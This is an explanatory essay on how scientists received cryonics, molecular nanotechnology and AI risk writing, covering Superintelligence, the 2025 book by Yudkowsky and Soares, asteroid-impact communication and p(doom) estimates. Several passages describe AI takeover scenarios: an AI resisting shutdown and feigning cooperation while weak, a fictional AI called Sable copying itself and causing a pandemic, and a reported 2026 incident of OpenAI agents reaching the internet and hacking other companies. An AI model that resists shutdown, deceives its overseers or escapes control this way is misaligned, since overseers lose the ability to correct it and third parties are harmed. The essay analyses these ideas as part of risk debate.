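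*Cold War* (Mike Darwin, 1991) is the fullest history of the quarrel between cryonicists and cryobiologists. Darwin was a leading cryonicist who called himself one of the war's "generals" and warned readers about his prejudices. He reports that relations began well, although cryobiologists were divided over the manuscript Ettinger sent them around 1963. In 1968 Arthur Rowe, later one of the sternest critics, gave technical advice by telephone to cryonicists who were about to freeze a body. Five researchers still sat on a cryonics advisory council in 1969. Their colleagues then pressed them to resign, and the measures grew harsher, as the table shows.

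| Date | Reported measure | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | Cryobiologists press colleagues to leave the advisory council | Darwin's account, partly from one of those concerned |
| Late 1970s | A president of the Society for Cryobiology threatens a maker of storage vessels with a boycott | One anonymous manager at the company |
| 1980 | A cryobiologist urges California's funeral regulator to stop cryonics organisations | His letter, which cryonicists obtained under a freedom of information law |
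| 1982 | The Society lets its governors refuse or expel cryonicists | The Society's own bylaws |
| 1985 | The Society's board keeps two cryonicists' abstracts out of its journal | Board minutes, as Darwin quotes them |

The Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995) allow two-thirds of the governors to exclude anyone who promotes freezing the dead "in the anticipation of their reanimation", so evidence of the rule does not depend on cryonicists' accounts. In 1989 the Society's vice-president denied on American television that it had a rule against cryonicists, but Darwin, who was on the same programme, was right that it did.

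The 1985 abstracts described cooling dogs and replacing their blood, work unrelated to freezing the dead. The board voted ten to none, with one abstention, to bar them because publication would harm the Society. Some months later, Peter Mazur, a governor of the Society, explained the reasons more fully in a letter to its lawyer. He thought that cryonics had no scientific validity, that media attention to it would hurt cryobiologists' careers, and that its practitioners were charging clients money. Some cryobiologists also envied the media attention. David Pegg, who worked on preserving organs for transplant, complained in 1989 that the media ignored his "valuable, serious work".

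The order of events does not fit Muehlhauser's account well. Several cryobiologists cooperated for about five years after Ettinger's book came out. Darwin says that cryonicists replied mildly until the mid-1980s and became aggressive only after the ban. If he is right, their disparagement of cryobiologists was a result of the exclusion and not a cause. As a partisan, he had reason to play down early insults, though he was open about the later ones and rather proud of them.

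The practice of cryonics may have done more than the publicity to bring about the Society's ban. In 1979, nine abandoned bodies were found thawed and decomposed in a cryonics society's crypt at Chatsworth, California. The sociologist Grant Shoffstall (2016), in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality*, calls this the most significant event in the history of cryonics. Darwin's article does not mention it. The Society adopted the ban three years after the discovery, and a profession that feared being confused with cryonicists had reason to do so even without jealousy.

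Threats of legal action changed cryobiologists' public statements about cryonics but not their opinion of it. The Society for Cryobiology's 1981 draft policy said that selling hope of revival bordered on fraud. After Darwin threatened to sue, the Society instead called cryonics "an act of faith, not science", according to *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010). It removed the bylaw in 2017, and in 2018 called cryonics an act of "speculation or hope". Cryonicists have also collected signatures from cryobiologists, ethicists and others for a *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics*, which describes their work as legitimate and based on science. But their magazine, *Cryonics* (2016), conceded that critics were raising much the same objections as half a century earlier.

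### Order, tone, money or chemistry

Publishing popular work first cannot be the whole explanation. Drexler published a paper in a leading journal five years before *Engines of Creation*, and he was gaining respect in 1998. But his technical work did him little good with chemists. *Nanosystems* contained calculations about machines that nobody could yet build, so chemists had no experiment to repeat. Computer scientists, who are used to designing systems on paper, gave the book a prize.

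Tone explains less about who succeeded than it seems to. Smalley and Drexler wrote their angriest letters more than three years after Clinton's announcement, so those letters were not why Drexler lost his place in the programme. Muehlhauser's report also describes people who disparaged neighbouring fields and succeeded. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that Richard Posner would study family law for six weeks and then write articles explaining why its specialists were "100 percent wrong". Law reviews eagerly printed such articles, and Baird himself got tenure for work of this kind. But Posner and Baird were lawyers criticising other lawyers in legal journals, and a conservative foundation was paying for new centres in their subject.

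Money and reputation better explain when the hostility arose. Chemists became openly hostile when a large federal programme was at stake and a famous article had linked the word "nanotechnology" to human extinction. Members of the public who wanted to know about cryonics often contacted the Society for Cryobiology. In both cases outsiders confused the new field with the old one, and scientists in the old one feared that this would harm their funding or reputation. That fear differs from envy, and courtesy does not remove it, but a clear difference in name and practice might.

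Scientists may have rejected both fields simply because the evidence was weak. Nobody has revived a frozen person, and the 2006 committee could not tell whether Drexler's factories would work. With stronger evidence, both fields would probably have found allies among younger scientists, whatever their founders had said. Publicity and public confusion probably made the rejection angrier and better organised, but it would be hard to show that they caused it.

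### AI risk writers and machine learning researchers

The early history of AI risk research resembles Drexler's in some ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked outside universities, had no degree and built his following online, much of it among programmers. In 2008 blog posts he mocked the excitement about neural networks, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, and he later admitted that they had gone further than he expected. This was worse than rudeness because machine learning researchers could see that he had misjudged their subject. In 2018 his institute decided to keep most of its new research private by default, which left those researchers with even less to check.

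Other AI risk researchers behaved differently. The Future of Life Institute built support for its 2015 open letter at a conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers from universities and companies met people who were worried about their work. The organisers kept the press out. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), written by Dario Amodei and other machine learning researchers, discussed accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its objective doesn't mention the vase, and proposed experiments. Stuart Russell, another AI risk researcher, had co-written the standard textbook on AI. A Nobel laureate led the opposition in nanotechnology, whereas Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, is one of the best-known people warning about AI.

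Who makes a criticism seems to matter as much as how harsh it is. In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted a prize at the largest machine learning conference and said in his speech that the field had become alchemy. He got a long ovation. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the remark insulting and wrong, but nobody asked whether Rahimi belonged there. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also compare the field to alchemy in their 2025 book, but a researcher who dislikes the comparison can dismiss them as outsiders.

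No leading AI society has a rule like the cryobiologists' bylaw, so risk researchers can present their papers at the main conferences if the work is good enough. However, the habit that Kaplan and Radin found among editors is common. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, two prominent scientists argued that AI research posed an existential threat, two argued that it did not, and the audience voted for one side. Such a vote leaves out questions such as which systems are dangerous, how soon, and what evidence would show it. A researcher who accepts an invitation to such a debate can ask the organisers to publish the points on which both sides agree.

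Nanotechnology also offers a better example of how to argue with a sceptic. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, debated the feasibility of molecular manufacturing with one of Drexler's supporters in long technical letters. He remained sceptical, but he later won a British grant to test whether a microscope's tip could carry out the kind of reactions it would need. His group flipped pairs of atoms on a silicon surface by mechanical force alone. This is very far from a molecular factory, but other physicists could repeat the result. A risk researcher who expects a model to deceive its testers could likewise ask a doubtful machine learning researcher to help design the test. They could agree beforehand which results would count against each of them, and publish the outcome together.

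## Writing a popular book about AI catastrophe

Drexler published *Engines of Creation* as a young engineer without a laboratory, whereas Nick Bostrom was an Oxford philosophy professor and the director of a research institute when he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both warned that AI could end humanity and became New York Times bestsellers. Bostrom differed from Yudkowsky and Soares on much else, including how certain to sound and what to ask of governments.

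### Bostrom's case for more research

Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people could have any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. Almost any goal would give it reasons to collect resources and to stop people from switching it off. While still weak, it would do best to seem cooperative. Bostrom was cautious about dates, but reported that experts gave human-level AI a sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century. He called the problem of controlling such a machine the "essential task of our age" and asked for research on it.

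Bostrom's academic position and his publisher, Oxford University Press, helped his credibility. Doof Media's *Superintelligence Manufacturing Credibility* (2015), a blog post, describes how critics could dismiss Yudkowsky as a school dropout who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction, but could not dismiss Bostrom this way. The post also credits Bostrom's book with persuading Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell to take up the subject. The book cannot have persuaded Hawking and Russell to do so, because they had published a joint newspaper article on the dangers of AI two months before it came out.

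Academic reviews were mostly positive. GlyphSignal's *Superintelligence* lists praise for the book's clear style from a journal of artificial intelligence, and praise from the journal *Philosophy*, whose reviewer thought Bostrom "more realistic" than Kurzweil. Miles Brundage, who later worked on policy at OpenAI, reviewed the book favourably in *Futures*, the oldest futurists' journal.

AI researchers were harder to convince. Russell praised the book, but Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni sent Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and asked when they expected it. Of the 80 who replied, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.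 Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that he had asked about timing, not danger. Someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years may still want research to start now, and most of the answers were compatible with Bostrom's own dates. Still, two years after the book came out, few of these researchers seem to have thought the matter was urgent.

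Oxford described the book's effects in a case study for the REF, the British government's 2021 assessment of university research. It reported sales of over 250,000 copies and credited the book and other work at Bostrom's institute with new safety standards and with making AI safety a priority for philanthropists. British universities receive public money partly according to how assessors rate such case studies, so Oxford had a financial reason to present the book's influence favorably.

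The best evidence of the influence of *Superintelligence* concerns funding. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, five months before his $10 million donation. Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who joined the field because of the book, and many prominent ones credit Yudkowsky's writings instead. Scholars have cited it thousands of times, but the total does not separate machine learning papers from philosophy papers, or approval from criticism. Rapid progress in neural networks probably also led to some of those citations.

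### The argument and launch of the 2025 book

Soares is president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which mainly did technical research until about 2022, when it shifted to warning about the dangers of AI. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described the resulting book as concise, about 60,000 words long, and written for a broad audience.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AI systems more than they design them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers. A system that learns to succeed at hard tasks will behave as if it wants things, but not necessarily the things its makers intended. Evolution, for example, favoured people who had children, but it also left people craving ice cream. They think a superintelligence with strange goals would have no use for people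 and would easily defeat them. They conclude that nobody should build one, because its makers would have no second attempt.

MIRI ran the launch as a campaign. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an employee explained that American pre-orders count most towards bestseller lists and that the lists can penalise bulk orders. The book came out on 16 September 2025 and reached seventh place on the New York Times combined nonfiction list and eighth among hardcovers, according to LessWrong readers in *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. One of them questioned how much the rank showed about sales, because the book had few Amazon reviews. MIRI (2025) reported that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported that translations had appeared in seven languages by June 2026.

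### Who liked it and who did not

Journalists disagreed sharply about the book. The New Yorker put it on a list of the year's best, while the Guardian's reviewer recalled that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. The same reviewer added that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right" (quoted in Currier, 2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*). A year later, some general readers still objected to the title, including Williams (2026), who called it hyperbolic in *Book review*.

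Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about neural networks, thought the book deeply flawed but worth heeding. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Marcus's list of the points on which he agrees with the book. Marcus accepts that AI might go rogue, that nobody knows how to make it behave in ways compatible with human interests, and that governments should be more concerned. He rejects the claims that a superintelligence would inevitably try to eliminate people and that nobody could stop it.

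People who already worried about AI were also divided. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, thought the book's first two parts were the best explanation of the basic risk for a general audience. He would tell readers to skip the third part, and thought the book left critical counterarguments unanswered. The forecaster Peter Wildeford found the central claims overconfident but the book "much-needed".

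*More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025) was much harsher. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk* and takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, called the book a regression because its authors answered objections already raised in 2008 and ignored most of what researchers had learned since.

### How certain to sound

Yudkowsky and Soares chose their title because they believe it, and write that they do not mean it as hyperbole. Writers who privately expect disaster but publicly call it a possibility would mislead their readers. Mowshowitz, agreeing with fellow blogger Raymond Arnold, adds that an eye-catching claim opens a discussion in which others can defend a milder one.

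The drawback of claiming certainty is that a critic can refute it with one plausible way to avoid catastrophe. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, Kraus (2025) asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed, and what will happen before anyone builds one. He thinks the authors settle none of these questions, but that even a small chance of extinction is too high. Marcus likewise shared the authors' concern but disputed their confidence.

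Yudkowsky and Soares's full claim is also narrower than their title. They predict that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence with methods "remotely like current techniques". Their institute, MIRI, has used softer wording elsewhere. *The Problem*, a free essay by Bensinger and colleagues (2025), calls human extinction "the expected outcome", and in May 2026 MIRI (2026) called catastrophe "the most likely outcome". A colleague who put the chance of catastrophe at 60% could defend MIRI's 2026 wording but not the book's title. Yudkowsky has told a reporter that his own figure is 99.5%.

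### A story or a general argument

Readers find it hard to imagine how software could kill them, and Bostrom's abstract writing didn't help them much. Tom Chivers of the Daily Telegraph found *Superintelligence* rewarding but difficult. Yudkowsky and Soares instead spend three chapters telling a story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, causes a pandemic and eventually takes over the world.

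Marcus objected that a story becomes less likely with each step it requires. If a takeover needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success, the whole plan has an 11% chance. Mowshowitz replied that Sable, the AI in the story, tries several routes and keeps backups. With three independent attempts at each step, each step succeeds more than 99% of the time and the whole plan about 92% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on what happens after a failure, because if one failed attempt leads people to shut the AI down, extra attempts make it more likely to lose.

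Kraus thought the people in the story were implausibly careless. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers barely test it, no law restrains them, and nobody suspects an AI when the cyberattacks and the plague begin. Events in 2026 fit parts of both the story and Kraus's criticism. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective, recounts that AI agents inside OpenAI got onto the internet in the spring and began hacking other companies in July. OpenAI's safeguards failed, and outsiders learned in August that the incident was worse than the company had first implied. But outsiders did investigate, and the public learned about the hacking within weeks.

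A story can make a danger vivid and still be wrong about how people would respond. Authors can reduce that problem by writing several stories, including one in which people notice the danger and act.

### How to treat opponents

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for comparing optimistic AI researchers to alchemists: if they are right, polite disagreement would understate a fatal mistake. But the comparison was easy for Collier to criticize. She pointed out that real alchemists took painstaking notes on their procedures, and that the optimists disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about facts rather than lacking respect for the problem.

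The central disagreement is whether AI will improve gradually or in a sudden jump. Gradual improvement would let researchers learn from the failures of weaker systems, but after a jump they may face a superintelligence unlike anything they have tested. Collier says that MIRI's older argument relied on a jump and that the book gives the idea two sentences. Mowshowitz denies that the argument needs a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even with gradual progress, some system will be the first that could kill everyone, and tests on weaker systems may no longer apply to it. They compare this to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars.

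Kraus doubts that the break between safe and deadly systems would be so sharp. Engineers who test each generation before building a slightly stronger one would not go from Earth to Mars in one step. Neither side can show how well safety methods carry over to much stronger systems, so this disagreement most needed a full chapter. A scientist who holds the opposing view will look for the best version of it in the book, and will probably distrust the rest of the book if it is missing.

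### How much technical support to supply

The authors kept the book short and put answers to objections in a long online supplement. This suited general readers, and Kraus used the supplement to state the authors' replies fairly. The short book did not satisfy Collier, who judged the printed text. She observed that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions around 2006, when he assumed programmers would write an AI's code by hand, and that he now cites engineers' growing of AI systems as evidence for those conclusions.

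Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied in the comment thread *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the type of AI had never mattered to the argument and that modern training only makes the problem harder. His reply is consistent, but if the conclusion would be the same for any kind of AI, discoveries about present systems can do little to weaken it, and a sceptic may ask what evidence would count against it.

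*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this objection. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in continued progress, but that does not remove the difficulty. The technical report for *The Limits to Growth* gave critics equations to rerun, which a supplement of questions and answers does not. Authors who cannot offer calculations can still list the results that would make them less confident.

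### What to ask for

Bostrom asked for research, which AI scientists could do themselves. The open letter of January 2015 made a similar request, and university researchers could apply for funding from Musk. Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to halt research that could lead to superintelligence. Under their proposal, nobody could own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. MIRI published a draft treaty when the book came out. According to Collier, mainstream safety organisations think such policies are unworkable and would ruin the economy.

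The authors' demand for a worldwide ban follows from their certainty. Suppose, for illustration, a modest law would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, while a campaign for a ban has a 5% chance of succeeding, which would cut the risk to 10%. Someone who puts the current risk at 95% would expect the campaign to reduce it by 4.25 points on average, over four times as much as the law. Someone who puts it at 20% would expect a reduction of only half a point, which makes the law the better choice. Colleagues who are worried but less certain can therefore reject the demand without being timid.

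Machine learning researchers also have more reason to resist a ban than a research programme, because some of them would lose their work under a ban. No survey shows how many rejected the book for that reason.

### Whose praise to seek

Musk and Gates, neither of them an AI scientist, made *Superintelligence* famous, and Musk soon gave money as well as praise. MIRI sought endorsements more systematically. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, sent advance copies to scientists and officials, and published favourable replies in MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. They came from three people who are not machine learning researchers, the geneticist George Church, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Bart Selman, a computer scientist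 at Cornell, also praised the book, but both had already publicly voiced concern about AI.

The individual endorsements are more informative than the list as a whole. The list shows only that some eminent people liked the book, because MIRI had no reason to print the views of those who did not. Schneier recommended the book to sceptics as well as believers. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. His blurb is more persuasive than unqualified praise because he plainly did not write it to please the authors.

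The strategy seems to have helped with officials. A campaigner says in *Today might be my last birthday* that the endorsements help make people in government listen, and members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced them. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. Before publication, however, Bourgon found that many officials praised the book privately but declined to comment publicly.

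Endorsements should matter less to scientists if Weingart is right that only specialists can grant scientific reputation. A machine learning researcher who thinks the argument is weak has no reason to change their mind because an economist liked it. Russell's praise for Bostrom carried more weight with such a reader because Russell had written a textbook. MIRI also advertised praise from the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Support from across the political spectrum may reassure a member of Congress, but some academics might take it as a sign that the authors care more about reaching the public than about peer review. Nobody has tested whether academics react this way.

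### Effects on the public and on scientists

MIRI says that interviews with the authors received millions of views and that strangers now know more about the issue. Its staff were judging their own campaign and admitted that it was early to assess the impact. The fundraiser that followed raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports new donations of $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. The book may have encouraged donors, but MIRI had not run a fundraiser for six years, so it had no recent result for comparison.

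Public attention did not last. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Soares with the remark that people had moved on. The worldwide headlines of September 2026 followed a warning by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, that AI could kill everyone by 2030, as Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. MIRI itself traces the new public debate to Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown from AI companies' chiefs and staff, and incidents involving rogue AI. The book may have prepared journalists to take these events seriously, but nobody can tell how much.

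Nobody appears to have measured the book's effect on scientists, for example by surveying machine learning researchers before and after September 2025. The available evidence of an effect is weak. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, invited Soares to speak there in February (Aaronson 2026), but Aaronson had endorsed the book before it came out. One of the largest machine learning conferences held a workshop on technical AI governance in 2026, but its first such workshop took place before the book came out.

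### When one book stands for a whole field

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote on behalf of themselves and their institute, MIRI, but outsiders often take them to represent everyone who worries about AI. Barnett and colleagues note that the AI safety community has no standard argument, and chose to answer this book because it "comes closer than anything else". Collier says that most people in the field have important disagreements with MIRI. Machine learning researchers who read only the bestseller will not learn about these disagreements, and may reject modest work on testing AI models because they reject the claim in the book's title.

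Colleagues disagree about how to respond. The blogger Aella compared the book's critics to astronomers who dispute a warning about an asteroid because the asteroid is 20% slower than the author says. She wanted reviewers to begin by saying that they were worried too. Collier had in effect already answered that the details matter because different accounts of the danger lead to different research and different laws. Reviewers can express worry and still dispute the details, as Shlegeris did when he recommended two parts of the book and rejected the third. Publishing a review in the same month as the book, as Collier did, also gives journalists a second view while they are still writing about the first.

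Organisations can also use the attention for their own work. The Center for AI Safety's *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* offers the book's readers a newsletter and the centre's own textbook. Others have written rival popular books, including Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). The next is Hinton and Barss's *Smarter Than Us*, for which Penguin Random House is already taking pre-orders. Critics who dismiss Yudkowsky because he has no degree cannot dismiss Hinton on that ground, so their reviews of his book should help to show whether they object to the author or to the warning.

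## Telling journalists how likely a catastrophe is

A writer can spend a chapter qualifying a claim, but an interviewer usually wants one number, and listeners tend to remember the number without the qualifications. Asteroid researchers have given reporters such numbers since the 1990s, badly at first and much better by 2025, so their experience is useful for judging the figures that AI researchers gave the press in September 2026.

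### False alarms about asteroids

In the 1980s, astronomers who warned about impacts from space complained that officials and reporters found the subject funny, a problem they called the "giggle factor". New evidence did much to end the ridicule. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater in Mexico as the probable site of the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and in July 1994 astronomers around the world watched a broken comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth.

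On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the office that announces asteroid discoveries for the International Astronomical Union, reported that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1998 XF11, would pass within about 50,000 kilometres of the Earth in 2028. He added that a collision was unlikely but that he could not rule it out. Media around the world reported the story, and the New York Post's headline was "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye". The next day other astronomers found the asteroid on photographs from 1990. With eight years of positions instead of three months, they calculated that it would miss by almost a million kilometres.

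Marsden's colleagues criticized him for not calculating a probability, not for lacking the old photographs. Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, showed that the measurements available on 11 March were already enough to rule out a collision. The asteroid's possible positions in 2028 formed a long, thin strip that came near the Earth but did not touch it. Marsden replied, correctly, that the publicity had prompted the search for the photographs, but a private request to the same observatories would probably have worked too.

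The Union then offered to have specialists review any prediction of a possible impact within 72 hours, before astronomers announced it. Teams in Pisa and at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote programs that calculate impact probabilities for each newly observed asteroid, compare their results and post them online. False alarms still occurred. In November 2000 the Union announced, after a review, that the object 2000 SG344 had a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the Earth in 2030. More observations ruled out that impact within a day. The reviewers had calculated correctly, but they looked foolish to readers who did not know that such probabilities nearly always fall to almost zero.

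### The Torino Scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, devised a scale to help reporters judge announcements of possible asteroid impacts, and astronomers adopted it at a meeting in Turin in 1999. The Torino Scale grades a possible impact from 0 to 10 by combining its probability with the energy it would release. At 0, the chance is negligible or the object is too small to matter. Objects at levels 2 to 4 deserve astronomers' attention, those at 5 to 7 are threatening, and those at 8 to 10 are certain to collide and would cause local, regional or global destruction.

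In 2005 astronomers reworded the Torino Scale, which rates the danger of asteroid impacts, because the old descriptions had alarmed people. They changed the label for Level 1 from "meriting careful monitoring" to "normal". They also added a note to the lower levels that further observations will most likely move the object to 0.

The system had its best-known test in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was 40 to 90 metres across, about the size of the object that flattened 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest in 1908. By late January the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, which put it at level 3. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had agreed years earlier to issue a notice at the 1% threshold, and it did so on 29 January.

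NASA put the probability of impact at 1.3% that day, 2.3% on 7 February and 3.1% on 18 February, the highest ever for an asteroid of that size or larger. It then fell to 1.5% on 19 February, 0.28% on 20 February and 0.004% on 24 February, and the asteroid returned to level 0. The European Space Agency's separate calculation peaked at 2.8%. Some newspapers called the asteroid a "city killer", but they also printed the agencies' explanation that such a probability often rises before it drops to zero. The European agency had published that explanation in January, and nobody had to retract anything when the probability fell.

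Three things helped the agencies. They had fixed the threshold in advance, so nobody could accuse them of choosing the moment for effect. Two groups working from the same public observations got nearly the same answer. The agencies had also told reporters what would probably happen next. Nobody seems to have measured whether the public trusted astronomers more afterwards, so the only evidence is that a four-week scare ended without the kind of complaints made in 1998.

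Readers learned more from the percentages than from the asteroid's level on the Torino scale. Because 2024 YR4 was too small to devastate a region, it would have stayed at level 3 even with a 50% chance of impact, then jumped to level 8 once impact was certain.

### Why the probability rises before it falls to zero

Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 1,300,000 kilometres long. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide and lies somewhere on that line. If the asteroid is equally likely to cross at any point, the chance of a collision is 13,000 divided by 1,300,000, or 1%.

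Another night's observations shorten the line by a tenth, to 1,170,000 kilometres. There is a 90% chance that the Earth is still on it, in which case the chance of a collision rises to 1.11%, even though the asteroid's path has not changed. Otherwise, the chance of a collision falls to zero. The average of the two outcomes, 0.9 × 1.11%, is still 1%, so a rise to 1.11% does not mean the original figure was too low.

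If each night's observations rule out a tenth of the remaining possible positions, the figure will typically rise about nine times, to around 2.6%, before it drops to zero. Of every 100 asteroids that start at 1%, 99 will miss, but someone who watches the figure rise for nine nights is likely to expect it to keep rising until the asteroid hits. Real calculations use a bell-shaped spread of positions instead of a uniform one, so the figure for 2024 YR4 fell over several days rather than in one step.

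A researcher who explains in advance why the estimated probability of a catastrophe would rise and then fall has predicted both changes, while the same explanation given afterwards seems like an excuse.

### What p(doom) measures

AI researchers have no number of this kind, only p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as half-joking shorthand among people who worked on AI and became news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly supported Coxon and put the odds above 10% within a decade. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, gave at least 10% and called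 that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) later collected higher figures, along with their differing assumptions.

| Who | Figure | Event | Time limit | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
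| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years | None given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | None given | None given | Axios |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given | None given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None given | None given | Klainerman |
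| Marcus Williams | 70%, reportedly | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |

These people were answering different questions. The event Amodei described could include disasters that leave most people alive. Hubinger's figure, spread evenly over ten years, comes to about 1% a year, while Williams's comes to about 33% a year. Irving's figure has no end date, so it can't be converted into a yearly rate. A newspaper that lists the six figures together makes them look like competing estimates of the same thing.

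No one calculates p(doom) from data. A researcher thinks about how soon very capable systems will arrive, how hard they will be to control and how governments will behave, and then settles on a number that feels right. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", which is how someone would describe a judgement. Axios observed that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, whereas almost nobody outside would accept that risk from a plane or a drug. Both interpretations are reasonable, because a researcher so unsure that 10% is the best available guess has still given a good reason for alarm.

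Yudkowsky and Soares, whose own estimates are among the highest, also distrust the practice of quoting probabilities of catastrophe. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading these numbers "like baseball cards". It also points out that the same number can have different implications for policy. Suppose one researcher puts the risk at 20% whatever governments do, while another thinks it is 40% without regulation and close to zero with it, and that regulation has an even chance of happening. Both would say 20%, and a reader who sees only that number cannot tell that the second researcher believes regulation would remove nearly all the danger. If people assume that high numbers mean nothing can be done, they may not try to prevent the disaster, and the forecast could help bring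 it about.

### Evidence that moves people in opposite directions

When astronomers measured 2024 YR4's position again, every team's estimate moved in the same direction, because they all used the same laws of motion. AI researchers have no shared rule for revising p(doom). In July 2026, agents at OpenAI began hacking other companies. One researcher may think such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. If she started at 10%, she should now say about 18%. A colleague who also started at 10% may think that early, visible failures let people fix the problem, and that they are half as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. He should now say about 5%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same news, but a reporter who calls them will now hear two different estimates.

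Researchers' estimates can change. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had long expected gradual progress and a good outcome, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. But outsiders cannot check whether he changed his mind by the right amount, and they cannot easily tell in which direction a public statement is biased. In a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that senior researchers soften their language for the press. Other people suspected that Anthropic was using fear as marketing shortly before it sold shares to the public.

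Asteroid researchers would recognise another problem, which is that a sensible warning will probably be followed by no catastrophe. If Hubinger's 10% is right, there is a 90% chance that people will still be alive in 2036 and able to remember his warning. Even a risk of 2% a year leaves about an 82% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. Anyone who gives such a figure should therefore add that the catastrophe will probably not have happened by the date, and that its absence will be weak evidence about whether the warning was sensible. Few of the September reports included this. The public will probably judge the warnings by what happens in 2030, the year in Coxon's headline, just as it remembered 2027 from *AI 2027*.

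Coxon's warning had included the word "could". The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects to people repeating such a warning as a deadline. He points out that a forecast that AI will have dangerous abilities by 2030 differs from a forecast that companies will release those abilities, safeguards will fail and everyone will die by then. Each step needs its own argument. He adds that multiplying guessed probabilities for the steps can mislead, because the steps may depend on one another.

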